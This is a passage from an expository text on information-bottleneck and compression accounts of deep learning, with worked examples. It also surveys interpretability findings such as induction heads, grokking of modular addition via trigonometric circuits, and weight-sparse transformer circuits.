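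They concluded that a network must compress in order to generalise, or do well on examples outside its training data. They reasoned that a fixed number of examples gives weaker guarantees for a more complex representation. If a representation takes only two values, a network trained on 1,000 examples has about 500 from which to learn what each value implies about the label. If the representation differs for every example, the network has only one example per value.

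In *Opening the Black Box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017) reported experiments with two phases of training, in which a network first fits the labels and then compresses the input. Conklin and colleagues credit Tishby and Zaslavsky's 2015 paper with predicting these phases, but Tishby and Zaslavsky describe a path through the layers of a network rather than phases over time.

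Those experiments used an artificial task in which networks predicted a yes-or-no label from 12 binary digits, giving 4,096 possible inputs. The networks had up to seven hidden layers, which narrowed from 12 units to 2. Their units used the tanh function, which maps any number to a value between −1 and 1. To get a finite amount of information, the researchers divided this range into 30 equal bins and treated activations in the same bin as identical. They trained 50 networks from different random starting weights. The layers gained information about the label during the first few hundred passes through the data, then lost information about the input over thousands of further passes.

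Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby believed that this second phase, compression, was largely why deep networks generalise. They attributed compression to the randomness of gradient descent, which estimates each adjustment from a small batch of examples. But when they trained networks on only 5% of the inputs, compression also removed information about the label, and the networks performed worse on the full set of inputs.

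The 50 networks started with different weights but ended up at nearby points on the information plane. The researchers also inferred from this that a huge number of different networks perform about equally well, and that attempts to interpret single weights or neurons "can be meaningless". If they were right, studying the information plane would be a better way to understand networks than studying individual units.

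### The trouble with bins

Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2019), in *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning*, reran the experiment with the original code and saw the same two phases. Then they replaced tanh with ReLU, a function more common in practice, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The compression phase disappeared from every layer that used ReLU. They found the same difference between tanh and ReLU when they trained larger networks on the MNIST digits and estimated information in a different way.

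An invented example with a single unit shows why. The unit receives −2, −1, 1 or 2 with equal probability, multiplies the input by a weight and applies tanh or ReLU. The bins are the same as in the 2017 experiments, with more of the same width added for ReLU, whose outputs can exceed 1.

| Weight | tanh outputs for inputs 1 and 2 | Measured bits, tanh | Measured bits, ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.01 and 0.02 | 1 | 0 |
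| 0.5 | 0.46 and 0.76 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 0.9999 and almost exactly 1 | 1 | 1.5 |

With a tiny weight, the two positive inputs fall in one tanh bin and the two negative ones in another. A moderate weight separates all four. A large weight pushes them to the ends of the range, so they fill only two bins again. As training makes the weights of a tanh network larger, the measured information rises and then falls. ReLU's output has no upper limit, so its measured information doesn't fall again.

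Yet the four tanh outputs differ from one another at every weight, so the unit always carries 2 bits about its input. When inputs are continuous, the true mutual information is usually infinite, because an exact number can have endless digits. Researchers need bins or added noise to get a finite figure, but the networks contain neither, as Saxe and colleagues point out. The choice of bins or noise is somewhat arbitrary, and it can give different scores to networks that produce identical outputs.

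They found problems with the rest of the theory too. Some networks generalised without compressing, and some compressed but generalised poorly. Networks that used all the data for each adjustment compressed about as much as those that used small random batches, so the randomness of gradient descent was not the main cause of compression. As the theory predicted, networks did lose information about inputs that were irrelevant to the task, but this happened while they were fitting the labels, not in a later phase.

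In *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks*, Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues (2018) added noise to the network itself, which makes the mutual information finite and possible to estimate accurately. They found that information about the input falls when the activations for examples of the same class cluster tightly. The older binned estimates had been tracking this clustering, which is a real geometric effect but not a loss of information. Goldfeld and colleagues also found evidence that compression and generalisation may not be causally related.

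Other measurements gave mixed results. Chelombiev, Houghton and O'Donnell (2019) used bins that adapt to the activations in *Adaptive Estimators Show Information Compression in Deep Neural Networks*, and found compression even without activation functions like tanh. The amount varied a lot with the starting weights, and only compression in the last layer was associated with better generalisation. *What Information Does a ResNet Compress?* (2020) argues that modern image networks compress during training. *Information Bottleneck* (2021) avoids estimation by studying networks whose activations can take only a limited set of values. All of these networks had a fitting phase, but in the tanh networks only the last hidden layer compressed.

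### A language model on the information plane

These disputes concerned small networks that classify inputs. In April 2026, Conklin and colleagues extended the measurements to large language models, where the old method of sorting activations into bins is impractical. A single passage of 512 tokens produces about 168 million activations in the largest model they studied, and sorting each one into 50 bins would take 50 times as much memory.

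They used a cheaper method called the soft-entropy estimator, which Henry Conklin had introduced in 2025. It works like this:

1. Treat a token's activations in one layer as an arrow, and scale the arrow to a length of one.
2. Compare its direction with 100 randomly chosen reference directions, and divide one unit of weight among them so that the closest get the most.
3. Average these weights over all the tokens and calculate the entropy of the result. It is high if the arrows point all over the space and low if they point roughly the same way.
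4. Do the same for each group of tokens with a shared label, such as every occurrence of "bank", and take the average entropy within groups, counting common labels more.
5. Subtract the average within groups from the total. The difference is the estimated mutual information between the label and the activations.

In a simplified example, there are two equally common tokens and two reference directions. One token always divides its weight 0.9 and 0.1 between the directions, and the other divides it 0.1 and 0.9. Averaged over both tokens, the weights are even, so the entropy is 1 bit. For each token alone, the entropy is 0.47 bits. The estimate is the difference, 0.53 bits. The researchers scale the result so that its maximum is 1, then average it over all the layers to get one figure for the whole model.

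For a language model, the input X is all the text up to the current token, and the output Y is all the text after it. Y includes more than the next token because, in training, errors on later predictions also affect how the model represents the current token. Almost every long passage occurs only once, so grouping activations by the full text would leave nothing to average over. Conklin and colleagues therefore use short sequences of one to four tokens. In "the cat sat on the mat", the one-token version groups the activations at "sat" with those at every other "sat", and the two-token version groups them only with those at a "sat" that follows "cat". They shorten the output in the same way. Four-token sequences are already so rare that the estimates become noisy.

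Their main results come from OLMo2, a family of models whose developers released copies saved throughout training. They measured each copy on 10,000 samples of web text. The 7-billion-parameter model first gained information about the output. Then, as its loss levelled off, it lost information about the input while keeping most of its information about the output. With three- or four-token sequences, information about both the input and the output fell in the later phase. The researchers suggest this is because the text before a point and the text after it are so alike that a model can hardly compress one without the other. The overall pattern was the same on two other collections of text, and with 50 reference directions instead of 100.

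The 32-billion-parameter model followed a similar path, but the 1-billion-parameter model completed the first phase and then wavered, drifting slowly away from the best trade-off. SmolLM2, a 1.7-billion-parameter model from another family, also failed to compress much. Conklin and colleagues conclude that models below 7 billion parameters struggle to compress late in training. By contrast, in Pythia, an older family, the 1.4-billion-parameter model compressed, while the 6.9-billion-parameter model was still gaining information near the end. Pythia models were trained on only about 7.5% as much text as the smallest OLMo2 model, so the researchers think the larger one was undertrained. The threshold probably depends on the amount of training data as well as the number of parameters.

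### Compression, preferences and benchmark scores

Conklin and colleagues measured how well a model compresses by dividing its information about the output by its information about the input. They compared this ratio and other measures with the average scores of 47 models from six families on six benchmarks. The benchmarks covered knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and following instructions. All the figures except the preference measure use one-token sequences.

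| Measure | Correlation with average benchmark score |
|---|---|
| Information about the input | −0.38 |
| Information about the output | 0.08 |
| Ratio of output to input information | 0.52 |
| Information about human preferences | 0.76 |

The better models thus tended to keep less information about the current token and to devote a larger share of their information to the tokens just before it. The correlation of 0.52 is useful but far from decisive, because the ratio accounts for only about 27% of the variation in the models' rankings. The ratio had almost no correlation (0.07) with how well models follow instructions.

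The strongest correlation, 0.76, was between models' test performance and how much information their activations contain about human preferences. Conklin and colleagues took 10,000 samples from a dataset in which people had marked one of two responses to a prompt as better, and estimated how well a model's activations distinguish preferred responses from rejected ones. The result suggests that which information a model keeps matters at least as much as how efficiently it compresses. The correlation may partly reflect the choice of data because, as the researchers acknowledge, the preferred responses were often more correct or relevant. A model that can tell right answers from wrong ones should do well on tests anyway.

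The same caution applies to these correlations as to the earlier one between bits per character and test scores. Still, the researchers predicted scores partly from a model's activations on ordinary web text, without using the test questions. They suggest using the ratio to decide when to stop training or which saved copy to keep, but haven't tested either use.

### What "optimal" means here

Conklin and colleagues report that models approach optimal compression, and that many different open models end up close to it. The true limit on the information plane depends on the data, and their attempts to calculate it failed for vocabularies above 50,000 tokens. They instead used the simpler limit that a representation can't have more information about the output than about the input, so a perfect ratio of the two is 1.

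They say that this bound is generally looser than the true one, and unpredictable data can make the gap large. Suppose that 11% of the labels in the animal task are wrong at random. A representation that keeps only whether the animal is a bird still has 1 bit about the input, but only 0.5 bits about the label. No representation could capture those 0.5 bits while keeping less about the input, yet the ratio is 0.5. A low ratio may therefore reflect noise in the data rather than waste in the model. Text is full of such noise, since many different words could come next.

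Backing off to short sequences also weakens the simpler limit, which is strict if X is all the preceding text. If X is only the current token, a representation can draw on earlier words, so it could in principle contain more information about what follows than about that token. Some of the four-token estimates do exceed the limit, which the researchers attribute to sparse data. This makes "optimal" a weaker claim than it seems. Models measured in the same way can still be compared, and Conklin and colleagues claim only that their estimates are useful for comparison.

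### Robins and penguins

A model that compresses well for predicting text may still discard distinctions that people care about. In *From Tokens to Thoughts*, Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025) looked for such losses by comparing more than 40 language models with the results of psychology experiments from the 1970s. In those experiments, people judged how well each of 1,049 items fitted one of 34 categories. For example, most people consider a robin a more typical bird than a penguin.

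The researchers first grouped the models' activations for the items into clusters, without using the human categories. The clusters matched those categories fairly well. The average model scored about 0.55 in its best layer, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. BERT-large, an older model with 340 million parameters, scored 0.60 and matched or beat models a hundred times its size.

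Most models captured typicality only weakly. Shani and colleagues measured how similar in direction each item's activations were to those for its category name, comparing "robin" with "bird", for example. For most models, the correlation between this similarity and people's typicality ratings was below 0.2. The layers that separated the categories best tracked typicality less well than the input layer did.

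They then scored sets of clusters on the sum of two quantities, with lower scores being better:

I(X;C) + β × (average squared distance of the items from the centre of their cluster).

C is the cluster an item belongs to, so the first term is the information the clusters preserve about the items. The second term represents lost meaning. For four items in two equal clusters, the first term is 1 bit, and the second is small if the items in each cluster have similar activations. The models' clusters scored better than the human categories at every number of clusters tested. Shani and colleagues conclude that language models compress aggressively at the expense of nuance, while people keep "inefficient" categories because they are useful for flexible reasoning.

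However, the comparison favours the models. The researchers found the models' clusters with k-means, which looks for clusters with the smallest squared distances from their centres, and those distances are one of the two terms in the score. People didn't form categories such as birds by minimising these distances, so their categories start at a disadvantage. The weak match on typicality is better evidence of a difference because it doesn't depend on this score. But it relies on one kind of similarity, and a model could hold information about typicality in some other form.

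Shani and colleagues also found no correlation between their score and results on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Conklin and colleagues report a correlation of 0.52, but the two findings don't necessarily conflict, because they measured different things. A model can form untidy clusters of animals and furniture and still use context efficiently to predict text. Anyone who says that better models compress more therefore needs to specify the measure.

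### Scrambled representations

Conklin and colleagues offer their method as an alternative to explaining networks circuit by circuit. It covers every layer of a model, needs only one run through the text and can compare models with different designs. In an accompanying essay, *I am, myself, a lossy compression*, Conklin argues that lossy compression discards irrelevant detail and so puts things that play similar roles close together. A model can then handle an unfamiliar prompt because it lands near familiar ones. On this view, the structure that explains generalisation belongs to the whole space of activations, and researchers who examine individual parts may miss it.

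The difficulty is that exact mutual information ignores closeness. It depends only on which inputs a representation can tell apart and how probable they are, so it stays the same under any re-encoding that can be reversed. Here are two ways for a pair of units to represent the four animals:

| Word | Readable code | Scrambled code |
|---|---|---|
| robin | +1, +1 | +1, +1 |
| sparrow | +1, −1 | −1, −1 |
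| trout | −1, +1 | −1, +1 |
| salmon | −1, −1 | +1, −1 |

In the readable code, the first unit is positive for birds. In the scrambled code, neither unit alone identifies birds, but an animal is a bird if the two units match. Both codes carry exactly 2 bits of information about the word and 1 bit about the label. But a unit in the next layer can pick out the birds only from the readable code, because it adds up weighted activations and checks whether the total is large enough. No choice of weights works for the scrambled code, so the network would need an extra layer to undo the scrambling.

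Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby saw this indifference as an advantage because it let them treat layers with the same information as equivalent, whatever their individual neurons encode. They also admitted that it has a "high cost", since mutual information alone can't distinguish a simple rule from an essentially random one. They addressed this by adding a little noise, which makes the measure depend on distance.

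The soft-entropy estimator depends on directions, so the objection only partly applies to it. For example, if we draw the two units' activations as arrows on a page and use right, up, left and down as the reference directions, each arrow points to a corner and splits its weight equally between the two nearest directions.

| Measure | Readable code | Scrambled code |
|---|---|---|
| Exact bits about the word | 2 | 2 |
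| Exact bits about the label | 1 | 1 |
| Estimated bits about the word | 1 | 1 |
| Estimated bits about the label | 0.5 | 0 |

The estimates for the word are equal, because scrambling only changes which word has which corner. The estimates for the label differ, because both birds point to the right in the readable code but in opposite directions in the scrambled code, where averaging them hides their directions. This kind of estimator can therefore give a lower score to information that is present but hard to use, which makes it better than the exact quantity for many purposes. It can also miss information that is easy to use, because it treats inputs whose arrows differ only in length as identical, although the next layer could easily tell them apart.

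The score can't distinguish a property confined to one unit from one spread across thousands. The reference directions are random, so rotating all the arrows together leaves the expected score unchanged, even though the rotation can spread a property in this way. The score also can't reveal properties that nobody has labelled. Researchers can use almost any label, such as the language of a passage, and a high score then means that activations for French text differ from those for English. To find out whether the network uses that difference to produce its answer, researchers have to change the activations or trace the calculation that follows.

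## Algorithms recovered from small networks, 2021 to 2026

Some networks are small enough for researchers to trace a calculation from input to answer and write it down as a series of steps. These descriptions are at Marr's middle level, that of representations and algorithms. In one case, addition modulo 113, researchers have studied both the steps and the compressed size of the weights, so we can compare what we learn from each.

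### Continuing a repeated pattern

Nearly all current language models are transformers, networks that keep a separate list of activations for each token. Attention heads copy information between these lists. For each token, a head compares a "query" computed from that token with a "key" computed from every earlier token. It turns the matches into weights that add up to 1, then copies a weighted average of information from the earlier tokens into the current token's list. Most transformers also have layers of ordinary units, which work on one token's list at a time.

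In December 2021, researchers at the AI company Anthropic published *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* on their website, the Transformer Circuits Thread. They had taken apart very small transformers made only of attention heads, and their most interesting find was the induction head. It depends on another head in an earlier layer. Suppose the text so far is "The cat sat on the mat. The cat":

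- The head in the earlier layer copies each word into the list of the word after it, so the list at "sat" now records that the previous word was "cat".
- The induction head matches the final "cat" with that record. It copies "sat" from there, which makes "sat" a more probable next word.

The same two heads then favour "on", "the" and "mat". The procedure works for any tokens, including pairs that never occurred in training, so it isn't a stored table of common phrases. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (*In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, 2022) therefore identify induction heads by giving a model a random sequence of tokens twice and checking which heads help it predict the repetition. Single-layer models don't have induction heads, because the circuit needs one head to use another's output.

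Olsson and colleagues suspected that induction heads account for most in-context learning, which they measured by comparing a model's loss on the 500th token of a text with its loss on the 50th. They followed 34 transformers through training and switched off individual heads more than 50,000 times. In models with more than one layer, induction heads formed early in training, at the same time as most of the in-context learning appeared. When they changed the architecture so that the heads formed at a different time, in-context learning improved at that time instead. Switching the heads off greatly reduced in-context learning in small models. For large models, they had mainly correlations, and they warned that something else might explain these.

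Later experiments support part of the claim. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) tested three models on predicting artificial sequences. With their induction heads switched off, the models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters fell to chance, and one with 3 billion did much worse but stayed above chance. Switching off the same number of other heads made little difference. However, *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) concludes from similar tests that in-context learning depends mainly on function-vector heads, which carry a representation of the task that the examples in a prompt illustrate. Few heads are both kinds. The induction head's mechanism is well understood, but how much it contributes to what larger models do is uncertain.

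Researchers can also partly explain how training produces induction heads. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) studied a modified transformer on a minimal in-context learning task. They proved that training moves the model's weights in at most 19 independent directions, and found in experiments that only three of these account for the induction head's appearance. The time until it appears grows with the square of the length of the input text.

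### A network that learns late

The fullest account of a learned algorithm concerns addition modulo 113, the table of 12,769 sums that two short Python programs can reproduce. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer on this task. The layer had four attention heads followed by 512 ordinary units, and each token had a list of 128 activations. The input was three tokens, *a*, *b* and an equals sign, and the output was a score for each of the 113 possible answers, which the softmax formula turned into probabilities.

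The network had to learn everything about the numbers from the sums. It received each number as an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input indicated that 6 comes after 5. The researchers trained it on 30% of the table, about 3,830 sums, and tested it on the rest.

The network soon answered every training sum correctly but did badly on sums it had not seen. After about 10,000 passes through the training data (epochs), its accuracy on the unseen sums rose to nearly 100%. This delayed change from memorising training examples to answering unseen ones correctly is called grokking, which Alethea Power and colleagues had first reported in 2022.

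By the end, the network's average loss on the unseen sums was 0.00000024. At that rate, encoding the whole table would take less than a hundredth of a bit, not counting the weights. The network predicts practically as well as either Python program, so its code length doesn't show how it adds.

### Adding by turning

Nanda and colleagues found that the network adds numbers modulo 113 by rotating around a circle. If we space the numbers from 0 to 112 evenly around a circle, each number corresponds to an angle, and adding two numbers corresponds to adding their angles. A full turn returns to 0, so a sum of 150 has the same angle as 37, which gives the remainder without division or subtraction.

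The network doesn't store angles directly. It stores their sines and cosines, and it does so for several circles at once. On each circle the numbers go round a different number of times, which is the circle's frequency. At frequency 1, each step from one number to the next is 360/113, or about 3.2 degrees. At frequency 14, it is about 44.6 degrees. The main network in the study used frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. It works as follows, with A, B and C as the angles of *a*, *b* and a possible answer *c*:

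1. The weights that convert tokens into activations supply the sine and cosine of A and B.
2. The attention heads and the 512 units combine them into the sine and cosine of the total angle, according to two identities from school trigonometry:

   cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B

   sin(A + B) = sin A cos B + cos A sin B

3. The output weights compare the total with each possible answer:

   cos(A + B − C) = cos(A + B) cos C + sin(A + B) sin C

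4. The network adds up the results for all the frequencies to get the score for *c*.

A cosine is largest when its angle is zero, so the correct answer, where C equals A + B, gets the highest score. Step 3 is easy for a network because cos C and sin C are fixed for each answer and can serve as weights. Step 2 is harder because it requires multiplying cos A by cos B, and units only add their weighted inputs before applying a simple function.

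Two of the four attention heads do some of the necessary multiplication. In each, the share of attention that each number gets depends on the sine and cosine of the two angles at a single frequency. The head multiplies that share by the information it copies, which contains sines and cosines at the same frequency. The other two heads mainly make the sines and cosines larger. Nanda and colleagues suspect that this compensates for a training method that keeps the stored values small.

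### Working out 3 + 5 modulo 7

With seven numbers instead of 113, we can do the calculation by hand. Adding 3 and 5 should give 1, because 3 + 5 = 8 and 8 − 7 = 1. At frequency 1, each step is 51.43 degrees, so 3 is at 154.29 degrees and 5 is at 257.14 degrees.

| Number | Cosine | Sine |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | −0.901 | 0.434 |
| 5 | −0.223 | −0.975 |

The identities give the cosine and sine of the total:

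cosine = (−0.901 × −0.223) − (0.434 × −0.975) = 0.62

sine = (0.434 × −0.223) + (−0.901 × −0.975) = 0.78

These are the cosine and sine of 51.43 degrees, the angle of the number 1. To score a possible answer, we multiply the cosine of its angle by 0.62 and the sine by 0.78, then add the products. The angle of the number 2 has a cosine of −0.22 and a sine of 0.97, so 2 scores (0.62 × −0.22) + (0.78 × 0.97) = 0.62. The table gives the scores for every answer at frequencies 1, 2 and 3.

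| Possible answer | Frequency 1 | Frequency 2 | Frequency 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.5 |
| 3 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.5 |
| 4 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.5 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.5 |
| 6 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.5 |

With frequency 1 alone, the right answer scores highest, but its neighbours 0 and 2 score nearly as high. At the other two frequencies, those neighbours are far from the right answer on the circle and score low. Adding the scores from all three frequencies gives the right answer a total of 3 and every wrong answer a total of −0.5.

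The larger margin shortens the code. If softmax converts these scores into probabilities, the right answer gets about 31% with one frequency and 85% with three. Encoding the answer then takes 1.7 bits with one frequency and 0.24 bits with three, compared with 2.8 bits for a uniform guess among seven numbers. Training to lower the loss therefore favors using several frequencies.

The same thing happens modulo 113. An answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998 at frequency 14, almost as much as the right answer, but −0.990 at frequency 35. If all five of the network's frequencies count equally, the wrong answer totals about 1.4 and the right answer totals 5.

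### Testing the explanation

Nanda and colleagues first noticed in the weights that the network's stored values for the 113 numbers strongly contained only six of the 56 distinct frequencies, and that later parts of the network used only five. The units' activations also rose and fell in regular waves as the inputs changed. Formulas with the sines and cosines of a single frequency captured at least 85% of the variation in 433 of the 512 units.

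A formula can match activations that have no effect on the answer, so the researchers also used ablation, removing or replacing part of a network to see what changes. They found ten directions in the units' activation space that carried the sine and cosine of the total angle for each of the five frequencies. These directions correspond to features in the full sense, because the network both represents the quantities and uses them.

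| Change to the network | Average loss |
|---|---|
| None | 0.00000024 |
| Replace 433 units with their formulas | 0.00000025 |
| Keep only the ten directions | 0.00000012 |
| Remove the ten directions | 5.27 |

A network that gave all 113 answers equal probability would have a loss of 4.73, so removing the ten directions made this network worse than guessing. Keeping only those directions slightly reduced its loss. The reduction is negligible in practice, since the loss was already close to zero, but it indicates that the network's performance didn't depend on anything outside those directions.

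The researchers trained four more networks that differed only in their random starting weights. All four used the same algorithm, but with different frequencies. One used four frequencies (2, 9, 19 and 31), and another used three (40, 44 and 53). As before, removing a network's frequencies made it perform worse than chance. Networks with more layers, other prime numbers or other amounts of training data gave broadly similar results.

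### Before the sudden improvement

Knowing the final algorithm allowed Nanda and colleagues to look for it in earlier versions of the network. They calculated how well each version did if they kept only the five key frequencies in its output, and how well it did on the training sums if they removed those frequencies. Training went through three phases:

- Memorisation lasted until about epoch 1,400. The network learned the training sums and did just as well on them without the key frequencies.
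- Circuit formation lasted until about epoch 9,400. The loss on both the training sums and the unseen sums hardly changed, but the network came to depend more and more on the key frequencies.
- Cleanup lasted until about epoch 14,000. The network lost its memorised answers, and its loss on unseen sums suddenly fell.

The trigonometric algorithm developed for 8,000 epochs while it was barely visible in the network's ordinary test results, because the memorised answers masked it. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) describes those answers as noise that hampered the general algorithm until cleanup.

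Weight decay pushed the networks to replace their memorised answers. This common training method steadily shrinks every weight unless keeping it large helps reduce the loss. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) gives a similar account, in which a memorising circuit competes with a generalising one. The generalising circuit is more efficient, meaning it can produce equally large scores for the right answers with smaller weights. When Nanda and colleagues trained networks without weight decay or any other form of regularisation, the networks didn't grok.

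Grokking also depends on the amount of training data. With enough training sums, the networks learned the training and test sums at the same time. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) notes that grokking becomes slower and harder when networks train on a smaller share of the data, especially on more complicated modular formulas.

### The size of the weights

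The measures used to find these phases require knowing the algorithm beforehand. A compression measure might detect the change without that knowledge, since a rule should take fewer bits to describe than memorised answers.

This isn't apparent from the raw weights. The dimensions that Nanda and colleagues give imply that their network had about 227,000 parameters. At 32 bits each, these take up about 7.3 million bits, more than 80 times the size of the table of sums. Ordinary file compression barely shrinks them, because the weights keep a lot of random detail from their starting values and from training.

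DeMoss, Sapora and colleagues (2024), in *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking*, removed as much of this detail as they could before compressing. They trained similar transformers on addition, multiplication, subtraction and division modulo 113, and measured saved copies of each network in five steps:

1. Approximate each table of weights as a blend of a small number of patterns. For example, a table with 113 rows and 512 columns has 57,856 entries, but ten patterns reduce it to about 10 × (113 + 512) = 6,250 numbers.
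2. Round the remaining numbers to multiples of a fixed step, so that the same values recur often.
3. Run the simplified network on the data, and reject it if its loss has changed by more than a set tolerance.
4. Compress the accepted weights with bzip2, a standard compression program, and record the file size.
5. Repeat with different numbers of patterns and rounding steps, and keep the smallest file.

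This is lossy compression of the network, in which the loss function determines which details matter. The file size is an upper bound on the Kolmogorov complexity of the simplified weights, since a shorter description may exist. DeMoss and colleagues report that their files were 30 to 40 times smaller than those from simpler methods.

In regularised networks, the size rose as the network memorised its training examples, then fell as it began to answer unseen ones correctly. Without regularisation, the size stayed high and the networks never generalised. The pattern remained when the researchers changed the tolerance, but almost disappeared when they left out the simplifying steps. A cruder version of the method, which only rounded the weights, did not show the pattern in some networks trained with ordinary weight decay.

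The main results come from networks trained with an extra penalty on weights that need many patterns to describe. The measure counts those patterns, so the penalty may have caused some of the fall in size. But the penalty applied throughout training, so it can't easily explain why the size first rose.

The files were also still far larger than the rule for addition. DeMoss and colleagues used a theorem that limits a network's error on new examples:

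error on new examples ≤ error on training examples + √((K + 2 log K + log(1/δ)) / 2n)

K is the complexity of the network, n is the number of training examples, and the limit holds with probability 1 − δ. The addition networks were trained on about 2,550 sums, so K must be below roughly 5,000 bits for the theorem to rule out total failure. None of the networks had a K that low. The 51-character Python line for the table takes 408 bits, less than a tenth of that threshold. The fall in size therefore brought the networks closer to a short program, but by less than half the distance.

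This is still a success for the compression view, because the same procedure detected a simpler solution in four arithmetic tasks without any knowledge of sines or frequencies. In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) take the fall in complexity as a sign that a network has replaced memorised facts with a principle that connects them. In *Deep learning as program synthesis*, Furman (2026) also discusses grokking in arguing that training resembles a search for programs.

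But the file size doesn't identify the principle. Four patterns for the frequencies 2, 9, 19 and 31 take about as much space as four for 31, 45, 49 and 52. The curves for addition and division have the same general shape, although the networks compute different things. DeMoss and colleagues observe that small weights and regular geometry are different ways for a network to be simple, and the measure is general because it doesn't depend on which one a network uses.

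File size may also be a late sign that a network has learned an algorithm. In Nanda and colleagues' network, the algorithm formed over thousands of epochs, and generalisation came only when the memorised answers disappeared. If DeMoss and colleagues' networks went through the same phases, the drop in file size mostly reflects the removal of memorised answers. Someone tracking only file size would then have little evidence of the algorithm while it was forming.

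### Networks made mostly of zeros

Nanda and colleagues' analysis took a lot of manual work. Language models are even harder to analyze because each unit connects to thousands of others and often takes part in many unrelated calculations. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (November 2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI tried to train networks that would be easier to trace from the start. They trained transformers on Python code and, after each adjustment, set all but the largest weights to zero. In the sparsest networks, about one weight in 1,000 remained.

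They then gave the networks 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two ways to continue a piece of code. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of parts, or circuit, that could still do it with all other parts fixed at their average activation. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those they found in ordinary, dense transformers that predicted code equally well. Removing only a circuit's parts from the network severely damaged performance on its task.

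The neatest example is a circuit that closes Python strings, which must end with the same type of quotation mark, single or double, that opened them. Near the input, one unit detects the opening mark, and another is positive if the mark is double and negative if it is single. An attention head in a later layer uses the first unit to find the mark and copies its type to the end of the string. The circuit has 12 parts and 9 connections.

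Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. An attention head averages a signal that is high at every opening bracket, and a later head checks whether the average is above a threshold. This method can fail on long lists because the average falls as more tokens follow the brackets. Suppose the signal is 1 at an opening bracket and 0 elsewhere, and the threshold is 0.15. After ten tokens, a nested list with two opening brackets has an average of 0.2 and a simple list with one has an average of 0.1, so the threshold separates them. After 40 tokens, the nested list's average is only 0.05, and the network should wrongly treat it as simple.

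Gao and colleagues tested this on the full network, which did fail on long nested lists. They also made it add a second bracket to a simple list by putting unmatched opening brackets in a comment before it. Even dense transformers of similar ability failed on the long lists. The researchers found these attacks because they knew the network's procedure. Its overall loss on Python code wouldn't have suggested them.

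A third circuit determines whether a variable called `current` holds a set or a string. One head copies the name `current` to the place where the program assigns its value. When the name appears again, a later head finds that place and copies the value's type from it. This resembles the induction head, where one head also stores information for another to match. The researchers were less sure that their explanation of this circuit was complete.

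Sparse networks need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense ones of similar ability. Making them sparser gives smaller circuits but worse predictions. Larger networks improve this trade-off, but the researchers could not yet keep the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They also tried training a sparse network alongside a dense one, with learned translations between their activations. In an encouraging but preliminary result, changing the sparse network's signal for the type of quotation mark also changed which mark the dense network predicted.

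Searching for the smallest circuit can also produce a misleading answer. *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, a forum post from February 2026, confirms that sparse networks usually have smaller circuits but gives several examples of circuits that misrepresent the full network. In one, the author searched for a circuit that predicts "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's, a rule with no basis in English, and found one with about 30 parts and more than 95% accuracy. The circuit for a sensible task, choosing "he" or "she", had about ten parts.

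In another test, the network had to complete sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged" with "him" or "her". The author searched for circuits using only sentences that had one man's name and one woman's. In those sentences, choosing the pronoun that matches the first name gives the same answer as choosing the one that doesn't match the second. Many of the circuits used the second method and failed completely when both names had the same gender. The full network got 81% of those sentences right, so it must have been doing something else. So the smallest circuit that fits the examples can be the wrong explanation.

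According to the post, the problem lies in the search rather than the sparse training. The post's experiments also set removed parts to zero instead of their average, which its author thinks may have made the circuits less faithful. This criticism applies less to the bracket circuit because it correctly predicted errors in the full network. Newer evidence that doesn't rest only on small circuits comes from *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), which finds that a substantial fraction of individual nonzero weights have an understandable role, far more than in dense models.

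### The choice of small tasks

These studies may make networks in general seem easier to understand than they are. Modular addition has a neat mathematical structure, and closing a quotation mark requires remembering one fact. Gao and colleagues say they chose the three circuits they studied closely "for their apparent simplicity", and each took a researcher about a day. They also acknowledge that the way more capable models do complex tasks may have no simple description. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) adds that large parts of even these small networks remain unexplained and that the approach is not guaranteed to extend to more capable systems. Nanda and colleagues make a similar concession about larger models, which use many more circuits on much harder problems.

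The objection is right that we can't use these results to estimate how often networks learn tidy algorithms, because researchers picked tasks where such algorithms seemed likely. But choosing the task didn't determine the algorithm. A programmer asked for addition modulo 113 would probably divide or subtract, as the two Python programs do, and nobody told the network to use circles. The researchers had to discover the method in its weights, and removing the parts that carried it out destroyed the network's performance. This shows that gradient descent sometimes finds a definite algorithm that a person can write down and test.

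Training doesn't always produce a general algorithm for modular addition. DeMoss and colleagues' unregularised networks could memorise modular sums but never learned to answer the rest. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Binary and Ternary Transformers* (2024) notes that networks that do generalise may use different algorithms, or several at once. How large language models do arithmetic is a separate question.

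## Correct answers produced by different internal workings, 2023 to 2026

Two networks that give the same probabilities have the same code length, even if they compute those probabilities differently. This is the most direct argument against understanding networks through compression alone. The two Python programs for addition modulo 113 illustrate it, but people wrote those programs, so training might still lead to the same method every time.

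### Two ways to add on a circle

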